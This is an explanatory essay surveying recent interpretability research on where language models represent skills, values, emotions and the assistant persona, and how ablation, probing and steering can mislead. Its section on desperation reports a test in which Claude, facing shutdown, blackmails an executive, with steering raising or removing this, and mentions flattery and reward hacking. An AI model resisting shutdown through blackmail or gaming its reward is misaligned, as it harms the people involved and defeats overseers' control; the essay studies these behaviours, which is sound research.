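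The cluster for theory of mind was much less selective than the clusters for language and hard maths. The researchers measured selectivity with d′, roughly the gap between a cluster's responses to two kinds of input, divided by the usual variation in those responses. The d′ was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for hard maths and 0.15 for theory of mind. Some visual clusters were about as unselective, such as the one for objects, at 0.14.

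The researchers also trained a version of the model without the spatial penalty. It predicted human brain activity about as well, and its responses to different kinds of pictures were about as human-like. So grouping similar units together made little difference to what these models computed. If someone found an honesty region in a model trained with the penalty, its location might mostly reflect the penalty.

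### What matched pairs leave out

None of Han's four domains tests whether a model chooses according to a value. The social tasks come closest, since in two of the nine the model judges whether an action is moral or socially appropriate. In one prompt, someone lets a colleague take all the blame for a mistake they both made, and the model must label this immoral. But a refund agent could label lying immoral and still lie to a customer, so neurons that affect the label may have no effect on whether the agent lies.

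It would also be hard to extend the method to values, because it finds neurons whose activation differs between two matched prompts. Suppose one version of a refund case entitles the customer to $40 and the other to $50, and the model is honest in both. The method would find neurons that represent the amount. If a disposition to be honest affects both versions equally, the relevant neurons will activate equally in both and score zero. Researchers would need pairs in which the model's preference changes but the facts and wording hardly do, and it isn't obvious how to write them.

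The same limitation applies to general machinery that all four domains rely on. If it behaves identically in both versions of a problem, it won't appear on any list, and the domains will look more separate than they are.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, seem at first to have found exactly what a search for values needs. They report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models, named after cells in the brain's reward system. (Their "neurons" are single numbers in the residual stream, like AlKhamissi's units, whereas Han's are in the MLPs.)

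They define the value of a partly written answer as

V(s) = the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer if it continues from s.

The prediction error compares the value before and after a step:

error = γ × V(after the step) − V(before the step).

This has the same form as the dopamine signal in neuroscience, except that the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers can measure V by letting the model finish the same partial answer many times. Suppose it solves a maths problem in 3 of 10 attempts from the beginning, but in 8 of 10 after a paragraph containing the key step. With γ close to 1, the error for that paragraph is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. If the next paragraph contains a wrong sign and only 2 of 10 continuations now succeed, the error for that paragraph is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

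Xu and colleagues trained one probe to predict the value and another to predict the error, then removed the probes' least important inputs. The probes predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of their inputs, and the researchers named the remaining inputs value neurons and dopamine neurons. The activity of one dopamine neuron in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

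Using the dopamine probe to pick one of four candidates that a model wrote for each paragraph improved accuracy on a set of maths problems. Accuracy averaged 72% across three models, compared with 66% for picking at random. But the value neurons predict with only modest accuracy, before the model starts writing, whether it will answer correctly. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, they rank the two correctly about 67% of the time. Question length alone achieves 62%, and in the smallest model it did better than the value neurons.

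The most striking result comes from setting 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero. The model normally solves 75.2% of the maths problems, and the table shows its accuracy after this ablation.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons that predict the next token | Neurons with the largest weights | Neurons picked by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
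| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

Wanda is a standard method for deciding which parts of a network engineers can safely delete. The controls make it very unlikely that ablating an arbitrary 1% of the neurons would have done as much damage. Ablating the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on two other sets of reasoning problems, by 40 and 16 points, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

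Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern may show the neurons are specific to reward. The pattern doesn't fit that explanation especially well, because factual questions also have right answers, so a general estimate of success should matter there too. A simpler possibility is that the ablation causes occasional errors, which accumulate over a long solution. If it spoiled 1% of tokens, a five-token answer would contain no errors 95% of the time, but a 200-token solution would contain none only 13% of the time.

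It's also unclear why losing an estimate of success would make a model fail. A student who can't tell how well an exam is going can still do the sums. The neurons may predict success because they help solve the problem.

Xu and colleagues call the ablations preliminary and note that the selected neurons may vary between probes or overlap with neurons that have very large activations. In a further test, ablating neurons with unusually large effects, selected in four different ways, did much less damage. They also say that the names are an analogy and don't establish a biological correspondence.

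### An estimate of success is not a motive

If every result holds up, value neurons represent the chance that an answer will be correct, which is a value function in the reinforcement-learning sense. But a model can represent its chance of success without being disposed to pursue success.

The researchers also chose what counts as success. They could record which of a refund agent's lies customers believe, give each believed lie a reward of 1, and train the same kind of probe. The probe might well find neurons that predict whether a lie will work. An honest model could have such neurons too, since it may understand which lies people would believe. The neurons would start to look like part of a motive if raising their activation made the model lie more often in many situations without making it worse at other tasks.

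Another result makes it unlikely that these neurons supply the model's goals. Xu and colleagues compared a model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model. At the strictest cutoff, the two sets of value neurons overlapped by 28%, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance. Much of the "reward subsystem" therefore existed before reinforcement learning. Representing whether a solution is going well would help a network predict text, because people write differently when they are about to get something right.

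The dopamine comparison also leaves out learning. Dopamine changes connections in the brain, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it replies, so when a "dopamine neuron" in the model becomes less active at a mistake, the model doesn't learn anything lasting from it.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can underestimate a part's contribution because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another to make up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect with individual attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text.

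They measured it using the score that a network gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by that amount, so

self-repair = (actual change in the score) − (change expected from the head's direct effect).

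Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but the score falls by only 0.2 when researchers replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The self-repair is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The ablation alone would make the head seem less than half as important as it was.

Part of the explanation is a rescaling step. Before a network computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. If the correct token's score was 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the amplification is 2%, the new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from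 later neurons that normally cancel some of the earlier components' output and have less to cancel once the head is removed.

This could make the domains in Han's study look more separate than they are, if a model can compensate for losing a few shared neurons but not for losing many specialised ones. The size of any such effect is unknown, because Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, while Han's group altered MLP neurons.

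Ablation can also cause failures unrelated to the ablated neuron's function, because setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that no real text would produce. Han and colleagues therefore preferred activations from a real alternative prompt, while Xu's and Jamaa's groups both set activations to zero. Zeroing may even explain Jamaa's odd result with the least active units, since an activation can be far below zero, which would make setting it to zero a large change.

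Even an accurate ablation can support the wrong label, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" in Jonas and Kording's games console showed.

Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of self-repair varied from one head to another, and varied greatly from token to token even for the same head. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by assuming that a fixed share of a head's effect, say 70%, is always hidden. Sometimes the network overcorrected, and removing a head that had been helping made the correct token more likely.

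## Searching inside models for values and motives

Several research groups have looked inside models for values in the ordinary human sense, such as benevolence or honesty, and for the emotions and character traits that might influence how a model acts. One group found them in neurons, another in attention heads, and others in directions or in a whole persona. These answers may conflict, or may describe the same thing at different scales. Neurons for grammar or arithmetic wouldn't explain why a refund agent tells the truth when lying would be advantageous, and neither would the "value neurons" that predict whether an answer will be correct.

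### Ten human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten kinds, including benevolence, power, security and tradition. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbours tend to go together and opposites, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) searched for all ten in language models. (This Han is not the one who led the study of 46 tasks.) They wanted to know whether a model uses the same mechanisms when it expresses a value unprompted as when someone tells it to hold that value.

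The researchers collected 26,334 value-related questions that real users had asked chatbots. The model answered them with no system prompt, and again with one telling it to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers subtracted the average activation on the answers that didn't from the average on those that did.

This gave an "intrinsic" direction and a "prompted" direction for each value. To test them, the researchers added each one to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it filled in a questionnaire that Schwartz wrote for people. The intrinsic directions raised the score for the target value by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and the prompted directions by 2.21, across ten values and five languages. The directions came from English text but also worked in Korean and Chinese, so they probably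 represent more than particular words.

To find out how much the two directions have in common, the researchers subtracted the overlap:

remainder = intrinsic − (intrinsic · prompted / prompted · prompted) × prompted,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the intrinsic direction were (3, 4) and the prompted one (5, 0), the overlap would be (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 4). The intrinsic remainders raised questionnaire scores by only 0.47 points on average, while the prompted remainders still raised them by 1.62. Most of what makes the intrinsic directions work is therefore something that prompting also uses, but prompting adds an ingredient.

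That ingredient seems to be largely obedience. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values, and adding the average difference made models more reliably follow an unrelated instruction about grammatical gender in translation. If this also holds for honesty, a shop that tells its agent to be honest may partly be making it more compliant, which is less reassuring if other people can also give it instructions.

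Han and colleagues also looked for "value neurons", meaning MLP neurons whose outgoing weights push the residual stream towards a value's directions. Some were shared between intrinsic and prompted expression, and others belonged mainly to one. Amplifying the shared neurons often increased expression of the value more than amplifying the others. Among the neurons specific to intrinsic expression, those for achievement responded to personal projects and overcoming setbacks, even in text that never mentioned achievement. Neurons specific to prompted expression responded more literally. Those for security, for example, responded to words like "warning" and "threat". The researchers selected neurons by their weights alone, so the set can include neurons that rarely become active.

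The shared directions even formed something like Schwartz's circle. This is good evidence that the model has learned how human values relate to each other, but a model that predicts human text would need to learn this whether or not it held any of the values itself.

Stronger steering raised questionnaire scores but lowered performance on a test of general knowledge, so the researchers used the strongest setting that lowered the test score by less than five points. The prompted remainders also made the model's wording repetitive, with only 20% of word pairs in its answers distinct, compared with 40% for the intrinsic remainders. The researchers chose the layer and strength using the questionnaire itself, so its scores probably overstate the method's effect somewhat.

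A set of text-based games provides better evidence of the model's dispositions than questionnaire answers such as "very much like me", because the games test its choices. Adding the power direction made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, and adding the benevolence direction reduced both.

### Good deeds, good sentences and good watches

A direction for benevolence is less useful if it also represents other things people call good. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models can distinguish moral value from grammatical quality and monetary value. They took 17 descriptions of actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. In a second set, each sentence mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist.

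People kept morality and grammar apart, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave 9.29 for grammar to a grammatical sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages, and −3.77 to an equally grammatical one about abandoning children at a rest stop. The commercial models in the study also kept grammar and morality apart, but the values that GPT-5.4 nano assigned to objects still had a correlation of 0.46 with the morality of the sentence.

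Morality affected the models' judgments of grammar and price, but their moral ratings hardly depended on either and agreed closely with people's. This confusion also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text are partly responsible.

They then tested whether the moral direction was causing the trouble. Simply removing it had no reliable effect, so they reversed it:

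new stream = old stream − 2 × (reading along the moral direction) × (moral direction).

A sentence's moral reading of 3 becomes −3. In Qwen2.5-7B, this change raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and also improved its grammar ratings.

An intervention can make a model worse for many reasons, but it's hard to see why a random disturbance would make it better at prices. The improvement therefore suggests that the model normally uses moral information where it shouldn't. However, reversing a direction is a cruder test than removing it, and the reversal didn't eliminate moral judgment. The correlation with human moral ratings on a separate set of scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68, so much of the model's moral knowledge must be available in other ways.

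Even the relationship between moral and economic good depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings of the two had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. An engineer who strengthens a "moral" direction in a refund agent may also change the agent's estimate of what the goods are worth, and the effect could differ from layer to layer.

As with the tasks that asked models to label actions immoral, these ratings don't show what a model is disposed to do.

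### Attention heads for honesty

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for values in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They studied six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They trained probes on each head's output at the end of a question and answer to make distinctions such as true versus false and harmless versus harmful. In Qwen3-8B, probes on fewer than 3% of heads exceeded 80% accuracy for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence.

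The researchers then nearly switched off the best 15% of heads for each quality and, for comparison, a random 15%. The table shows the share of answers that a separate model judged to have the quality, averaged over the six models tested.

| Quality | Normal model | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 61% | 48% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | 82% | 73% | 48% |
| Harmlessness (two tests) | 44% | 37% | 24% |
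| Coherence | 76% | 68% | 44% |
| Complexity | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Verbosity | 91% | 92% | 93% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones for the first four qualities, although not in every model. In Llama 3.2-3B, switching off random heads reduced harmlessness on one test more than switching off the harmlessness heads did. Complexity and verbosity don't seem to depend on a small set of heads.

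Fifteen per cent is also a lot of heads, about 150 of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1-8B. The heads for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped substantially, and switching off one set affected the other two qualities. This overlap is in tension with the paper's mathematical argument for combining values, which assumes that few heads are shared. Where honesty and harmlessness did share a head, their directions were mostly at right angles, so one head can carry distinct information about both, and a list of heads is too coarse to separate the two values.

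The test may also measure something other than honesty. It consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, so a model can fail it because it has learned a myth. The refund study counted a false statement as deception only if the model had already shown that it had the correct information. Some of the "honesty heads" may help a model recall facts or resist popular errors, and have little to do with its willingness to lie. Ma and colleagues found that switching off the selected heads didn't noticeably harm prediction of ordinary text. This makes general damage less likely, but it doesn't show whether the heads affect knowledge or honesty.

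Strengthening the heads had smaller effects than removing them. Honesty rose by 3 points in Llama 3.1-8B, 5 in Qwen3-8B and 7 in Yi-1.5-9B. When the researchers strengthened all six qualities together, Qwen3-8B's harmlessness on one set of questions fell from 66% to 60%. They acknowledge that their interventions don't completely establish causality.

### The best place to change a behaviour

Even a large improvement from steering would be weak evidence that honesty is in those heads, because steering somewhere else might work just as well. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using the same test of misconceptions and an older model, Alpaca-7B. A standard steering method improved the model's truthfulness much more when they applied it to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes than when they applied it to 16 random heads. Many researchers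 would have concluded from this result that they had found the truthfulness heads.

Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the probed heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these heads, editing that head alone was enough, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The probed heads' earlier advantage seems to have come from the original steering method, which calculates its edits from the same activations the probes use.

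This weakens steering as evidence for value heads more than it weakens ablation. Ablation tests which components the model's normal behaviour depends on, while an optimised edit tests where someone could change that behaviour. You can turn off a lamp at the switch, at the fuse box or by unscrewing the bulb, so succeeding at one of these doesn't show that the light comes from there.

The same distinction explains a surprising result about facts in Peter Hase and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J answered correctly, such as the country of a university in Madrid, and used causal tracing to find the layers that carried each one. Then they edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, such as Sweden. The main editing method achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the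 last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding where tracing had found each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

That comparison alone would be a somewhat unfair test of causal tracing, because when almost every edit works, there is little variation in success left to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing barely improved the prediction even though there was plenty of room to do so. Tracing helped most reliably when the task was to make the model produce the right answer from a scrambled input, which is the situation causal tracing itself creates and not something anyone needs in practice.

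Hase and colleagues suggest that layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters.

Some locations in a model are still better to edit than others, but the reliable way to find them is to try editing there. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) later found that researchers had been fine-tuning in poor locations inherited from earlier methods, and got better results after testing locations systematically.

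Values may be harder to edit than facts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tested whether editing could make a model judge as a particular expert does, and concluded that such behaviour is often not localised or stable enough to edit reliably. Edits produced small, useful shifts but worked less well when the expert's judgments were far from the model's own.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localised editing with ordinary fine-tuning on corrections that overseers had made to AI agents. Localised editing usually didn't beat fine-tuning. But in all three runs on one model and one run on another, fine-tuning failed to preserve good behaviour and made the agents more likely to ask a question the user had already answered. The paper describes localised editing as useful but limited, which seems about right.

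### Desperation and blackmail

A clerk may cheat a customer because she is desperate for money, even though she doesn't value cheating. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text.

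The resulting directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Suppose a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" direction is more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg, although the user sounds equally cheerful.

To test whether these directions affect preferences, the researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Under the usual formula,

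chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

Adding the "blissful" direction to the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, adding "blissful" to one would lead the model to choose it about 77% of the time, while adding "hostile" instead would reduce that to about 15%.

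Across 35 emotions, the directions whose activation best predicted Claude's preferences without steering also had the largest effects on those preferences when added, with a correlation of 0.85. This link makes the result better evidence than a single successful steering experiment. But the researchers applied the steering to the description of the activity, so they may have made table formatting seem blissful without changing how much the model liked pleasant activities. Seth Herd's theory of the critic had the same problem.

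In a test scenario described by the news site The Decoder, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that the company will soon shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that Claude normally resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on flattering users and on reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). The weights and the scenario were the same throughout, so a model's conduct can depend heavily on a temporary internal state.

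*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how ablation results can mislead. The author tested a 48-layer model that normally resorted to blackmail in 67% of runs. Removing a "decision direction" from every layer cut blackmail to zero, but all 15 outputs were gibberish, so the model hadn't become better behaved. Removing random directions also ruined the text in three of five attempts.

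Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude's states deserve to be called functional emotions, as Sofroniew's group calls them. Brain imaging hasn't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, so they think a consistent "fear" direction looks more like a learned concept of fear. They also argue that human emotions reorganise how a person thinks, by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that Claude's don't. The second claim goes further than their evidence. A transformer computes attention from the residual stream, so adding the "desperate" direction could well change what later heads attend to, and they didn't measure this.

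These states are brief, which matters more for a question about values than what they are called. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current words, whether the user's, Claude's or a fictional character's. Sofroniew's group found no persistent activity that represents Claude's own mood, though they note that the model can track one by attending to earlier tokens. Any lasting disposition would have to be in the weights, which determine when the "desperate" direction becomes active and what the model does then.

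### The assistant as a character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, while answering questions designed to reveal personality. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the differences, depending on the model.

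The most important direction was much the same in all three, with fantastical characters at one end and reviewers, consultants and the model's ordinary assistant persona at the other. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, they found a similar main direction, from flippant and bitter to conscientious and calm. They defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation when the model is itself minus the average when it plays other roles.

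A less important direction in Qwen and Llama ran roughly from intuitive to analytical roles. The default assistant was far from both ends. That seems to count against the idea that the assistant's good character comes from being analytical, though Lu and colleagues found this direction hard to interpret. In Qwen, it could equally be read as running from empathetic to blunt.

Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt another identity. When asked to play an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

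The researchers also developed a gentler intervention, which acts only when the model strays too far:

new activation = old activation − axis × min(reading − floor, 0).

Suppose the axis has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the reading is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of the axis and brings the reading back to 5. Applying the floor reduced harmful answers to such role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It worked well only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. The best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

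The axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, not how good it is. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. If a company trained its refund agent to cheat customers, keeping the agent close to its usual character would presumably preserve the cheating.

Models also left their usual character without anyone asking them to. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding, but drifted from it when users described emotional problems or pressed the models about their nature. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. The persona therefore seems to depend heavily on the current conversation.

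Some of the axis existed before the model became an assistant. Adding it to models that had only been pretrained made them describe themselves as therapists or consultants more often. Post-training seems to build on helpful characters that models have already learned from human text.

### Neurons, heads, directions and personas

These findings can fit together because heads and MLPs all add to the same residual stream. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, this lets researchers break the stream down into contributions from each component. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the same applies to the reading along any direction:

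reading for honesty = reading at the start + contributions of the heads + contributions of the neurons.

Suppose a model's reading along an honesty direction starts at 0.2, the attention heads add 0.4 and the neurons add 0.9, for a total of 1.5. A researcher who studies the heads will find some of the honesty, one who studies the neurons will find more, and one who studies the direction will see the total. The heads and the direction are not competing locations for the value, because the heads contribute to the total measured along the direction. On this view, a persona is a position on many such directions at once.

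Some evidence supports this picture. In Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues found that their benevolence directions were more similar to other researchers' directions for altruism and forgiveness than their power directions were. So researchers looking for values and researchers looking for character traits found related directions. The strongest effects in several of the studies were also in the middle layers. But this doesn't make the middle of the network a region for values, because most of the important neurons for language, logic, physics and social reasoning are in the middle and later layers too.

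Ma and colleagues attribute honesty to a small set of specialised heads, while Wang and Veitch found that random heads could control truthfulness equally well. This disagreement is harder to reconcile, but both could be right if the model normally relies on some heads and an engineer can override them by intervening almost anywhere in the model. Nobody has yet checked this by running both tests on the same model.

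Steering can also change behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The preference experiment on Claude added emotion directions at half the average size of the residual stream, which is a strong intervention. The evidence would be more convincing if small, natural differences in a direction predicted what the model was about to do, and removing those differences changed its decision.

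For the refund agent, researchers could record the honesty direction in ordinary conversations, work out which heads and neurons contribute to it, and cancel only those contributions. If the agent's honesty depends on this direction, the agent should start lying to customers while retaining accurate information about what the shop owes them. The researchers would need to run the test with written reasoning both on and off, since the agent might rely on different components in each case.

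## Automatic and deliberate processing within a single pass

Turning off a model's written reasoning may not stop it from deliberating, because it could do something similar in the layers it runs through before each token. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), which found that Claude relies on a small set of internal representations when it reports and reasons, while much of its routine processing happens without them.

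### Global workspace theory

The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people have access to so little of what their brains do. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for jobs like recognising faces or keeping balance, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. You can then talk about it, reason with it, or use it in a new task. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, later proposed that neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting. Dehaene and Naccache explain the theory in the first of three commentaries that Anthropic invited, which appear together as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on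 Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The theory resembles dual-process theory in some ways, because practised skills run without the workspace and deliberate reasoning needs it. Gurnee's group takes no position on the separate question of whether Claude experiences anything.

### The Jacobian lens

In people, the usual sign that information is in the workspace is that they can report it. Gurnee's group therefore looked for activations that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ they calculated

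J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t).

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ for the token in position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer for the token in position t′, which is the same token or a later one. The fraction is the rate at which the final stream changes as the earlier one changes. Both streams are long lists of numbers, so the fraction is a table of these rates, called a Jacobian. The average covers many pairs of positions in a thousand ordinary texts.

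To read the activations h_ℓ at some point in a new text, the researchers compute

word scores = W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ),

where "norm" is a rescaling step and W_U is the table that the model itself uses at the end of a pass to turn the stream into a score for every token. The words with the highest scores are the ones that these activations generally dispose the model to say.

The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose a nudge in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text, 1 in a second and 2 in a third, for an average of 2. The same nudge might raise the score for "8" by 3 in the first text, which asks about legs, and by nothing in the others. The average for "8" is only 1 and would approach zero over a thousand texts.

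This gives one direction at each layer for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that you can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The researchers can therefore split any activation into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in activations.

Barez and colleagues note that the lens works mainly on single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which works out the mathematics behind the lens, calls it approximate and limited in its applications.

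### Holding a thought while writing something else

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the lens at one depth and "seven" at a later one. Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting.

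Mentioning a concept in the prompt had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to think about it, so this is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems. Better evidence is that telling the model that a concept was irrelevant made the concept appear much less often than mentioning it without any instruction. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often it appeared, just as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one anyway.

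The researchers then tested whether these representations affect what the model says. They asked it to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model said "Rugby".

The researchers also tested whether any representation of rugby would have worked as well. They derived directions for concepts by another method and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part carried only 6% to 7% of the variation. But when they made equally large changes with each part, swapping the J-space part put the new answer among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

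### Reasoning without writing it down

Completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" takes two steps, identifying the animal and recalling how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated intermediate word produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

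Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it. If the "ant" direction already contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to choose again with a single letter. "Repeat" appeared in the lens after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping one for the other reversed the choice in both cases. So a plan in the J-space can determine what a model chooses without any written reasoning. The experiment doesn't show why the model favours repeating what made it happy, or where that preference is.

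The same representation can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question, though, only 76 of 192 such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Numbers did particularly badly, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

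### From Spanish to French

The clearest evidence for a division between automatic and deliberate processing comes from tasks that use the same fact in different ways. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, followed by a task, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
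| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. Continuing the text requires the information that it is in Spanish, but the model doesn't get this information from the J-space. "Spanish" still appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so someone who only read the lens would have concluded that the model was using the word every time.

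A second experiment shows that information can enter the J-space when a task requires it. Claude can continue a text with regular line breaks, which requires it to keep track of the length of a line. As it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty places in the text and the model answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

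### Removing the J-space

Gurnee's group then removed the contents of the J-space more broadly. At each token, across a band of layers, they set the stream's component along each of the ten most active directions to zero. They did not ablate directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the intervention wouldn't simply block its answer.

The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. Scores on two-step reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero under the heaviest ablation. Scores on ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia questions, translation and sonnets also fell, to well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

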